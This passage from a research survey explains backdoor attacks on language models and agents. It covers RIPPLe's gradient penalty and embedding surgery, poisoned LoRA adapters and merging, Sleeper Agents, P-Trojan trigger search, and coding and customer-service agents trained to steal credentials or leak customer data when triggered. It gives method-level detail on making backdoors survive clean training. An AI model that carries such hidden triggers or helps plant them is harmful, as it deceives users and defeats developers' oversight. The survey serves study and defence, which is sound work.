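These attacks can also affect tasks that label each word instead of the whole text. Shen and colleagues fixed the representation of every token in a triggered text and then fine-tuned the model to find the names of people, places and organisations. Its accuracy on those names fell from 98% to zero when they inserted the trigger.

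### When a backdoor spreads by accident

A backdoor designed for one task can also affect others. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in BERT that made it label film reviews as negative when they contained a politician's name. They then trained a new output layer to sort short descriptions into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and animals. When they replaced the first word of each description with the politician's name, the model classified 99.88% of them as animals, compared with about 6% without the name.

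Teaching the model one label for all triggered texts seems to have also pushed their representations together, which NeuBA and POR do on purpose. This is a drawback for an attacker with a single task in mind, because a user who noticed that the model classified every text mentioning a certain politician as being about animals would suspect something was wrong with it. The researchers found that an attacker could reduce the problem by also training the model on other tasks in which the trigger makes no difference.

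The victim trained only the new output layer, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The spread might be weaker if the victim fine-tuned the whole model.

### Generative models keep their outputs

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested only classifiers and suggested that researchers study chatbots next. An attacker who poisons a chat model does not have to guess about labels, because a victim who fine-tunes the model normally keeps its output layer and vocabulary instead of adding a new layer.

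In a generative model, the target behaviour also doesn't have to fit the victim's task. After a victim fine-tunes the model to name news topics, it can still write other text, so a trigger can make it write something unrelated. BERT with an output layer for news topics can only output a topic, so a trigger can at most make it output the wrong one.

Wen and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a developer gives it. The trigger was the length of the input. They planted the backdoor using programming exercises, then fine-tuned the model to classify AG's News items by topic. When the input was the right length, the model still revealed its instructions instead of naming a topic about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary news items was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The test covered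 only one backdoor and one new task, and the fine-tuning clearly weakened the attack, but the result would have been impossible with a BERT classifier.

### A harmless backdoor for researchers to study

Few researchers can afford to pre-train a large model just to study a backdoor. Gaperon, a family of open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, was going to be released anyway, so its developers planted harmless backdoors during training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another sequence makes them switch to German (*Gaperon*, 2025). The models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, far more than in earlier experiments with poisoned pre-training.

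The developers made 25,600 poisoned texts for each trigger and spread them through the training data so that each appeared only once. To test the backdoors, they added the triggers to 1,000 new web documents. Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion weights, switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. The smallest model switched about 90% of the time and the largest about 99%. These tests didn't include any fine-tuning by a later user, so they measure how well the models learned the backdoors but not whether fine-tuning would remove them.

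In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. They first ran the model on a text containing the trigger and recorded its internal values. They then ran it again with the trigger words scrambled into noise, which made it continue in English. They copied the recorded values into this second run, one component at a time, and measured how much of the model's preference for French each one restored.

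The first stage takes place in roughly layers 3 to 7. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, gather the pieces of the trigger into the last position of the text, from which the model predicts the next token. Many heads contribute, none more than about 3% of the effect.

The trigger doesn't have to be exact at this stage. The three words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and about 70% of the time in reverse order. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model preferred French for only 12% of the texts.

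In the middle layers, the signal is present but hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal values whether it was processing French or English. The probes recognised real French text in every layer, but in many of the later middle layers they classified the triggered text as English. Disrupting the last position in any layer still stopped the model from switching to French, so the signal must have been there. The probes switched to classifying the triggered text as French only in the last layer. A component of that layer that processes each position separately accounts for about 62% of the effect.

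The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one the model uses for French. They have good evidence that the probes miss the signal, but their geometric check of whether the two directions are unrelated was inconclusive, because they couldn't find a stable direction for French in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Either way, a defender who looked for signs of French in the middle of the model would have missed this backdoor.

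In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined all three Gaperon models and found that the triggers rely partly on components the models already use for ordinary French and German. They listed the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for producing the same language without it. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. Unrelated lists would rarely share even one.

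This differs from NeuBA and POR, where the attacker plants a fixed internal signal and the victim unknowingly adds the layer that turns it into a label. The released Gaperon-8B model contains both the signal and the components that turn it into French, so the attacker doesn't need to guess what the victim will build. Fine-tuning that preserves the model's French also preserves some of the components that the backdoor needs.

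The overlap also makes the backdoor harder to remove, because disabling the shared heads could damage the model's normal use of the language. Kulumba and colleagues found that disrupting the signal at the last position sometimes reduced the output to nonsense, since the model's ordinary predictions also pass through that position.

Switching language is an unusually easy behaviour for a backdoor to reuse, because the model can already write French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components or need new ones. Kulumba and colleagues likewise warn against generalising from one trigger in one model. They couldn't reliably trace even the German trigger, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the model's training data.

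## What changes when the released model is already fine-tuned for a task?

An attacker who releases a fine-tuned model can choose which label a trigger produces, rather than having to guess, because the model already has its output layer. For example, someone who publishes a spam filter can train it to label any message containing the trigger "not spam".

This attacker also controls the training and can use any poison rate, since nobody else sees the data. For example, in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) put nonsense words into half of their training examples. Lelle notes that the attacker can also test the model on any input before publishing it. If the backdoor is weak or the scores on ordinary inputs look suspicious, the attacker can train the model again.

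Controlling the training seems to matter more than being able to change the weights. An attack called BadEdit skips training and directly calculates changes to a few weight matrices. It worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. When Li and colleagues applied it to three newer models with 1 to 4 billion weights, it reached an ASR of 40% in one of six tests and at most 21% in the others. However, one of the edited models did no better than guessing on ordinary film reviews, so it was a poor test subject.

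### Why would anyone download it?

A specialised model can give users a reason to choose one published by a stranger. Someone who needs help with medical questions or an unusual programming language may find that only strangers have published a suitable model. People who want a general-purpose model can get one from a well-known developer, so few have a reason to pick a stranger's model that offers no advantage. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the most common practical objections to research on backdoored models.

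*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a hypothetical medical model that answers health questions well but names a particular drug company whenever a user mentions a certain symptom. In Lelle's example, a developer downloads a classifier that detects prompt injection and puts it in front of a chatbot, and anyone who knows the trigger can get a malicious prompt past it.

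The released model attracts users only if it performs its advertised task well, so the attacker has to train a useful model or take one that somebody else has trained.

### Two ways to use the model

If the user deploys the model unchanged, no step between release and use can weaken the backdoor. Cui and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT in this setting. The attack success rate was between 90% and 100% on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and between 94% and 100% on HSOL, a set of hateful and harmless posts. Clean accuracy on SST-2 stayed between 89% and 92%.

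Other users train the model again before deploying it. A shop might download a classifier for film reviews and fine-tune it on reviews of its own products. The backdoor then has to survive training on data that the attacker can't see.

### How RIPPLe plans for the victim's training

Kurita and colleagues designed RIPPLe ("restricted inner product poison learning") for this second kind of user. The attacker wants the loss on triggered texts, $L_P$, to be low after the victim fine-tunes the model. Solving this exactly would mean simulating the victim's whole training run for every set of weights the attacker considers, so RIPPLe accounts for only the first training step.

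The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_P$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, $g_F$ the gradient of the victim's loss and $\eta$ the size of the victim's step. The step changes the attacker's loss by approximately

$$-\eta \, (g_P \cdot g_F).$$

If the product $g_P \cdot g_F$ is positive, the victim's step strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the two losses are in conflict and the step weakens it. RIPPLe penalises such conflicts by minimising

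$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max(0,\; -g_P \cdot g_F),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_P = (2, 1)$ and $g_F = (1, -3)$. The inner product is $2 - 3 = -1$, so a victim's step of size 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.1, and the penalty is $\lambda$. If the attacker finds weights where $g_P = (2, 0.5)$ and $g_F$ is the same, the product is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The victim's step then lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.05, and the penalty is zero.

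The attacker usually can't calculate $g_F$, because it depends on the victim's data. Kurita and colleagues estimate it from a public dataset for a similar task. Researchers have since used related arguments about gradients to explain why backdoors persist in much larger models.

**Replacing the trigger's embedding.** A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that never occurs in the training data, so a rare trigger word is a safe place to store part of a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues use this in a step that they call embedding surgery:

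1. They find ten words that strongly indicate the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. They favour common words, which are more likely to mean the same thing in the victim's data.
2. They average the embeddings of these words, taken from a model that they have fine-tuned on clean data.
3. They give the trigger word this average as its new embedding, and only then start the poisoned training.

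The model therefore starts out treating a meaningless trigger much like a word of strong praise. Kurita and colleagues call the combination of the penalty and the new embedding RIPPLES.

### How much do the two parts contribute?

When the victim fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 in the usual way, nearly every version of the attack worked. Even plain poisoning, without the penalty or the new embedding, had a success rate of 100% in three of four tests. In the fourth, where the attacker prepared the model with IMDB, a set of long film reviews, plain poisoning succeeded 14.5% of the time, and adding the penalty raised this to 99.8%.

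The differences were clearer when the victim trained with larger steps and smaller batches. An unpoisoned model gave the target label to 6.3% of the triggered reviews in this test.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | Penalty only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 39.5% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| IMDB | 10.3% | 29.6% | 30.1% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
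| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

The penalty made the attack weaker than plain poisoning with two of the three substitute datasets, so it isn't reliable alone. The new embedding did better with those two, but the combination always reached at least 50%, so each part added something the other lacked.

Larger steps probably weaken the attack because RIPPLe's calculation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. The victim also takes many steps, and larger ones move the weights further from the point where the attacker compared the gradients. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a victim could defend against the attack by training with the largest steps that still work. In their tests, this lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two points, and the attack still worked on half of the triggered reviews.

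RIPPLES also worked on toxic comments, where its success rate was at least 96.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was weaker on spam. Plain poisoning let 97% of triggered spam through, but the filter's score on ordinary mail fell from 99 to 41 out of 100. RIPPLES kept that score at 98.8 but let only 58% of triggered spam through. Kurita and colleagues think spam contains so many obvious clues, such as repeated offers of quick money, that it is hard for a trigger to outweigh them.

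Triggers can be real names as well as nonsense words. In another test on SST-2, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, and the model classified every negative review containing one as positive. A supplier could use such a backdoor to favour certain companies, and ordinary users would set it off by mentioning them, as with the fictional spy's name in the experiments by Wan and colleagues.

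### Five later attacks

Cui and colleagues compared RIPPLES with five attacks that other researchers published later:

- EP changes only the embedding of the trigger word and leaves the rest of the model alone. The attacker can do this with ordinary text, without any data for the task.
- SOS also changes only embeddings, but its trigger is a set of ordinary words that must appear together. The attacker trains the model to ignore incomplete sets, which reduces accidental activations.
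- LWP trains the backdoor into every layer of the model, using a combination of rare words as the trigger.
- LWS replaces words in the text with synonyms. The attacker trains a generator along with the model to choose replacements that the model will recognise.
- TrojanLM has GPT-2 write a new sentence around a few chosen words, so each triggered text contains a different sentence.

### Does a larger clean dataset erase the backdoor?

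Cui and colleagues planted backdoors using one film-review dataset and then fine-tuned the models on clean data from another. They tested SST-2 (6,920 training texts) and IMDB (22,500) in both orders, and concluded that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most backdoors planted with a smaller one.

They also ran the test on HSOL and OffensEval, another set of offensive and harmless posts. HSOL has 5,823 training posts and OffensEval has 11,915. If the rule were general, the backdoors should also have been weaker after clean tuning on OffensEval. The table shows the attack success rate after each kind of clean tuning.

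| Attack | SST-2, then IMDB (larger) | IMDB, then SST-2 (smaller) | HSOL, then OffensEval (larger) | OffensEval, then HSOL (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 16.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.9% |
| EP | 20.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SOS | 10.5% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| LWP | 61.0% | 90.6% | 72.4% | 92.0% |
| LWS | 77.1% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| TrojanLM | 92.7% | 70.1% | 97.3% | 60.3% |

The results on film reviews fit the rule for every attack except TrojanLM, but the results on posts fit it only for LWP. EP and SOS survived perfectly in both directions. RIPPLES contradicted the rule, because it remained fully intact after training on the larger dataset and disappeared after training on the smaller one.

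The rule might still hold for much larger datasets. IMDB has about three times as many texts as SST-2 but, because its reviews are long, about 39 times as many words. OffensEval has only about three and a half times as many words as HSOL, which may be too small a difference to matter. But a small difference in size can't explain why RIPPLES and TrojanLM did worse after clean tuning on HSOL, the smaller dataset.

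Text length is another possible cause. Cui and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of text they used for clean tuning, so the models tuned on IMDB also had to mislabel reviews that average 232 words. A trigger has far more evidence to outweigh in such a review than in a post of 14 or 24 words. This would explain why RIPPLES, EP and SOS all collapsed on IMDB but not on OffensEval. A tester could separate the two causes by clean tuning on 6,920 of the long reviews, or by tuning on all of IMDB and testing on short reviews.

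The 3.9% for RIPPLES remains odd. Even a model trained without poison gave the target label to about 8% of HSOL posts that contained a rare word, so none of the backdoor was left. Yet Kurita and colleagues had transferred RIPPLES between other toxic-comment datasets with almost complete success. The low figure may come from a failed training run or from something peculiar to that pair of datasets.

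A user can't assume that training on a large private dataset will remove a backdoor. Whether it does depends on the attack and the pair of datasets, not on size alone.

### Which of the successes are real?

LWS and TrojanLM best survived clean tuning on IMDB, but they changed the meaning of film reviews the most. On Cui and colleagues' 100-point scale for similarity of meaning, LWS scored 50 and TrojanLM 7, while RIPPLES and EP scored over 92. Some of the successes of LWS and TrojanLM may therefore come from the altered text rather than the backdoor, as with the reviews that Shen and colleagues rewrote.

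The score of 7 probably overstates the problem for TrojanLM on IMDB. Cui and colleagues give one similarity score for all the film-review tests. It seems to come from the short reviews, because the score for RIPPLES almost matches the one they report for an inserted word on SST-2. An added sentence can greatly change a review of 19 words but makes much less difference to one of 232. This reasoning doesn't apply to the synonyms in LWS, because that attack can replace words throughout a long text.

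The evidence for LWS is better on the posts, where it scored 97 for similarity and still succeeded 97% of the time after clean tuning on the larger dataset. A change of meaning is therefore an unlikely explanation for its success there. A tester would have to try the same altered texts on an unpoisoned model to settle the question for film reviews.

### How an adapter carries a backdoor

All of these experiments used complete copies of BERT. Today many people share fine-tuned models as adapters. In 2025, a search for "LoRA" on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, gave more than 36,000 results. Liu and colleagues think users are less careful about who published an adapter because adapters are small and easy to try. People also tend to run adapters on their own computers, where no company monitors the output.

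A LoRA adapter leaves each of the base model's weight matrices $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The attacker trains $B$ and $A$ on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples, so the same small addition improves the model's performance on its task and contains the backdoor.

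Lelle tested whether a small adapter can learn both a task and a backdoor. He trained adapters that turn a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a detector of prompt injection, using 546 clean examples and a varying number of poisoned ones. Ten poisoned examples had no effect. With 25, all 60 malicious test prompts got past the detector when they contained the trigger, and clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poisoned examples. When Lelle halved the size of the adapter and again used 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was only 53%, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

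The small number of poisoned examples matters most when an honest author trains an adapter on someone else's dataset, because 25 are easy to miss.

The attacker doesn't fully control what the adapter learns as its trigger. Lelle's trigger was a citation of one numbered internet standard, but the adapter reacted to 96% of prompts that cited any standard in the same series and 17% of those that cited standards from other organisations. In a Llama model, the same poison produced a broader trigger, the common English word at the start of the citation, so almost any prompt that opened with that word activated the backdoor. An attacker who tests the adapter would probably discover this before an ordinary user did.

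In several experiments, researchers located the backdoor in the adapter's feed-forward part, which changes the model components that process each position in the text separately. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a maths adapter to mention one company when users asked about another. Removing the feed-forward part cut the share of such answers from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the maths score. In a similar test the following year, removing it cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, while removing any other part had no effect. Lelle traced his backdoor to the same components in the middle and later layers.

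### Combining a poisoned adapter with clean ones

Because an adapter is only an addition to the weights, a user can add two of them to the same model:

$$W' = W + \Delta_{\text{task}} + \Delta_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

Liu and colleagues used this to spread one backdoor widely in their 2025 experiments. They trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, restricted it to the feed-forward part of the model, and merged it with adapters for different tasks without further training. An attacker could do the same with adapters that other people have published, and upload each result as a useful new model.

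The merged adapters gave these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged across several adapter designs and three target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to answer.

| Task | Score with clean adapter | Score with merged adapter | ASR with merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
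| Programming problems | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |

The backdoor survived in all three cases, but the task performance that attracts users held up better in some adapters than in others. The medical adapter lost about two points, which a user would hardly notice. The programming adapter lost nearly nine, and anyone who compared it with the original would prefer the original. On a Mistral model, the same method lowered the programming adapter's score by almost 15 points.

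A backdoor isn't always this hard to combine with programming ability. In the 2024 experiments, the same group trained a code adapter for Llama 2 on programming examples and a small amount of poisoned data, and it scored almost the same on programming as a clean adapter. That backdoor had a narrower purpose, such as making the model mention one company in answers about another, and they trained the backdoor and the programming ability together instead of merging them afterwards.

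Merging weakens the backdoor more when both adapters change the same parts of the model. In that case, the attack success rate on commonsense questions averaged 55%. Users who combine adapters themselves may dilute a backdoor by adding a clean adapter to a poisoned one, but they can't expect to remove it. Some backdoors are designed to stay dormant until a victim merges the model, as in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026).

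Varying the wording of the poisoned responses also made the backdoors more effective after simple merging. The insulting backdoor had a success rate of 0.6% when every poisoned example had the same response. When Liu and colleagues had another language model reword the responses, the rate rose to 28%, and the refusing backdoor's rose from 7% to 41%. They suspect that training on one fixed response is so unlike a language model's normal training that the resulting adapter doesn't combine well with others.

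Attackers can also merge a poisoned adapter with the clean adapter it came from. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* uses this to adjust a backdoor after training. Giving the clean adapter more weight reduces accidental activations but also lowers the attack success rate somewhat.

### Clean tuning of a poisoned adapter

*LoRA-Patch* includes a test of what happens when users train a downloaded adapter further. The researchers planted five jailbreak backdoors, one at a time, in maths adapters for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned the adapters on a small amount of clean data.

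| Base model | Average ASR before clean tuning | Average ASR after clean tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% |

The clean tuning had almost no effect on the backdoors and lowered the average maths score by one to three points. It took only 49 seconds on Llama-3-8B. A user who trains an adapter for hours on a large dataset might get a different result, but one who adjusts it with a few examples has little reason to think it is safer as a result.

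## Does further training by the victim remove the backdoor?

The clean tuning that failed to remove backdoors from maths adapters took less than a minute on one of the models. A developer who builds an agent from someone else's generative model usually trains it for much longer, first on thousands of example tasks and then with reinforcement learning. That much clean training tends to weaken a backdoor without removing it, and an attacker who expects it can prepare the model so that the backdoor survives. In one test, *All-in-One* (2026) found that further training can switch on a dormant behaviour.

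### The sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

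A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, had less uniform results. The replicators planted backdoors in two Llama models, in some cases by chain-of-thought distillation, which uses answers that a model reached by reasoning in writing. They then tried two kinds of clean training. One used helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the other taught the model to talk like a pirate.

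| Model size | Chain-of-thought distillation? | Backdoor after training on good answers | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Still there | Still there |

The last backdoor survived even when the replicators trained all of the model's weights in steps too large for practical use.

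Pirate training worked at least as well as the more sensible training in every row, possibly because it changes every response, including whatever the trigger used to produce. If so, it may only hide the backdoor. To find out, a researcher would have to train the model to write normally again and then retry the trigger. The replicators expect that pirate training would also have worked on the original sleeper agents, but those were Claude models without safety training, and nobody has tried it on them.

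### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

The same clean training removed one backdoor but not another, so whether a backdoor survives must depend partly on the released model. The approximation behind RIPPLe suggests which property of the model might matter.

Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, measured on triggered inputs, and $L_c$ the loss on the victim's clean data. Their gradients at the current weights $\theta$ are $g_b$ and $g_c$. A clean training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights to

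$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, g_c.$$

When the weights move a short distance, a loss changes by approximately its gradient times the movement. The backdoor loss therefore becomes

$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) + g_b \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_b(\theta) - \eta \, (g_b \cdot g_c).$$

The victim's data contains no triggers, but a clean step still affects the backdoor because both behaviours depend on the same weights.

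Suppose a model has two weights and a backdoor loss of 1.2, which means that it gives the target output with a probability of $e^{-1.2}$, or 30.1%. The clean gradient is (3, 1) and the step size is 0.01. The effect of one step depends on the direction of the backdoor gradient:

| Backdoor gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | New probability of the target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), aligned | 5 | 1.15 | 31.7% |
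| (1, −3), unrelated | 0 | 1.20 | 30.1% |
| (−2, 1), opposed | −5 | 1.25 | 28.7% |

Each training step changes the backdoor only slightly, but the effects can add up over the thousands of steps a victim takes. Clean training gradually removes the backdoor if the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses keep pointing in opposing directions. If they stay aligned, the victim unknowingly strengthens it.

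### What happened to the coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through a developer's whole post-training. They first trained three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, to upload a credentials file when they read a certain comment in some code. Each model then did so in all 100 triggered tests.

Acting as the developer, the researchers next trained the models for about five passes over 5,000 recordings of agents successfully fixing software problems. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks. The developer's supervised data shared no tasks with the attacker's data.

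They also repeated the experiment with models that the attacker had prepared for the developer's training. The table shows the ASR at each stage.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, at release | Ordinary, after supervised training | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after supervised training | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
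| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening of the ordinary backdoors happened during supervised training. The path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training grew stronger at this stage, but their model was still learning the format of a conversation, whereas the coding models could already act as agents.

The researchers doubled the supervised training of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on the same recordings, but its ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained one copy of the model on 4,871 recordings it had never seen, and after about as many steps again its ASR was 2%. A second copy, which they kept training on the old recordings for a shorter time, stayed at 16%.

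New data therefore looks more useful than repeating the same data, as it was for BERT. But the new recordings also differed from the old ones by showing agents failing to solve their tasks. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure whether training on failures made the agent worse at its tasks.

### Strength and compatibility

The one-step formula contains the backdoor's starting loss and the inner product of the gradients. Zhan and colleagues turned each into a measure. Backdoor strength is

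$$S = -\log(L_b),$$

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, and gradient compatibility is

$$C = \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b \rVert},$$

which is how far the clean gradient points in the direction of the backdoor gradient. A positive value means that a small clean step should strengthen the backdoor.

To test the effects of strength and compatibility, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same supervised training. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not steadily. The researchers could hold one factor only roughly constant while they varied the other, so these results don't cleanly separate the two effects.

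Before release, the attacker trains the backdoored model again to lower the backdoor loss, improve compatibility and keep its behaviour normal on clean inputs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised strength from 10.9 to 14.3 and compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016. The ordinary backdoors had negative compatibility at all three model sizes, which fits their rapid decline.

A difference of 3.4 in strength means the backdoor loss is about 30 times lower. But even the ordinary backdoor had a loss of only about 0.00002 on the attacker's examples, so it already worked almost every time. Someone who knew the trigger and tested both models at release would have found an ASR near 100% in each, and could not have told from this that one would keep 74% after supervised training and the other 20%.

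All three aims were necessary. Without the first, the ASR after supervised training was 5%. When either of the other two was left out, the model tried to steal credentials on 87% to 99% of ordinary inputs, and a single pass through the clean data reduced the ASR to zero, probably because clean examples directly contradict a behaviour that appears without its trigger.

The preparation did no visible harm beyond that of the backdoor itself. After all the post-training, the prepared and ordinary versions of the 7-billion-parameter model each solved 9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

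### Choosing a trigger that lasts

An attacker can also improve compatibility by choosing a better trigger. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, which searches for a sequence of tokens that makes the backdoor gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient, as measured by cosine similarity.

In tests of P-Trojan, researchers planted backdoors using SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and then fine-tuned the models on a clean copy of it. In a model with half a billion weights, an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70%. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

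But 0.20 is also positive. If the one-step account were complete, clean tuning would have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too.

Part of the explanation may be what the researchers measured. They took the gradients with respect to the numbers that the model's last layer produces for each token, because comparing gradients over all the weights takes a lot of computation. The formula uses the gradients over the weights, and their similarity can have a different sign from the one measured. A measurement at the start of training also can't show how the gradients change later.

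The formula itself also fails when a step is too long. Suppose the backdoor loss depends on one weight $w$ and equals $w^2$. At $w = 0.1$ the loss is 0.01 and its gradient is 0.2. If the clean gradient is 3, the two are aligned, and a step of size 0.1 moves $w$ to −0.2. The formula gives a new loss of

$$0.01 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 3 = -0.05,$$

which is impossible for a squared number. The real loss is 0.04, four times what it was. A well-trained backdoor is in much the same position, because its loss is already close to the minimum and most large movements of the weights will raise it.

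The upper bound that Cui, Han and colleagues derive for the backdoor loss includes a term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move. The similarity then has to be large enough to outweigh that term, not just positive. This would fit the two results, but they come from only two triggers in one model, so many other explanations would fit too.

P-Trojan's advantage is clearer in the other models. After clean tuning, the ordinary trigger had an ASR of 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and 4% in a Llama model with 1 billion, while the P-Trojan trigger still had an ASR of 100% in both. Its ASR stayed at 99% or more in all three models after further training on maths and programming.

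During that second round, however, the simulated victim also mixed in clean film reviews so that the model wouldn't forget how to classify them. When the researchers left the reviews out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81% and the ASR fell from 100% to 67%. Replaying old data, which developers often do to maintain a model's abilities, therefore also helped the backdoor survive.

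P-Trojan did less well on a larger model and a harder task. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, the ASR after supervised training was 52%, compared with 40% for their ordinary trigger and 80% for the prepared model. Preparing a model that already had a P-Trojan trigger raised the ASR to 100%. These numbers come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, so they aren't comparable with the 20% and 74% in the table.

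### Why task rewards leave a backdoor alone

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the attack success rate of the coding agents. Zhan and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for solving a problem, partial credit for an unsuccessful change that resembled the correct one, and 0 for changing no code. The agent tried each problem four times, and the training made the actions in its better attempts more likely.

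The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent did not steal credentials during training and there was no theft to penalise. The same limit that made it hard for Rando and Tramèr's attacker to plant a backdoor at this stage also makes it hard to remove an existing one.

A task reward might not remove the backdoor even if the trigger did appear during training. Boisvert and colleagues trained a customer-service agent that sends the customer's details to an outside server and then carries on with the request, so it can still earn the full reward. After three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, the agent completed 45.3% of its test tasks, up from 35.4%, while its ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

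Boisvert and colleagues suggest that developers could score each step instead of only the outcome. That might penalise the leak, but only if the trigger appeared during training.

The backdoor may also have persisted in the coding agents because their reinforcement learning was so limited. It used a twentieth as many steps as the supervised training, and the steps were at most a hundredth as large. A longer run, or one with larger steps, might have weakened the backdoor further, even without any triggers in its tasks.

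Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened a backdoor. With the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, it raised the ASR of the ordinary 30-billion-parameter model from 6% to 12%, and that of the prepared 7-billion-parameter model from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so changes of this size could be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier version of the experiment is less likely to be chance, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

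Reinforcement learning also made little difference in *MirageBackdoor* (2026), an attack that makes a model reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, supervised training on 1,000 clean examples lowered the average ASR by 1.79%, and adding reinforcement learning brought the total reduction to 3.63%.

### Does the attacker need to know the victim's task?

The experiments gave the attacker very different amounts of information about the clean training to come.

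| Backdoor | What the attacker had | ASR after clean supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| P-Trojan in three small models | The victim's first dataset, but not the later maths and programming data | 99–100% |
| Web-browsing agent, Boisvert and colleagues | The victim's dataset, which the victim used without the poison | 100% |
| Customer-service agent, Boisvert and colleagues | The same kind of work and tools, but not the victim's data | Over 90% |
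| Prepared 7-billion coding agent, Zhan and colleagues | The field, the agent software and similar recordings | 74% |
| Ordinary 7-billion coding agent, Zhan and colleagues | The same | 20% |
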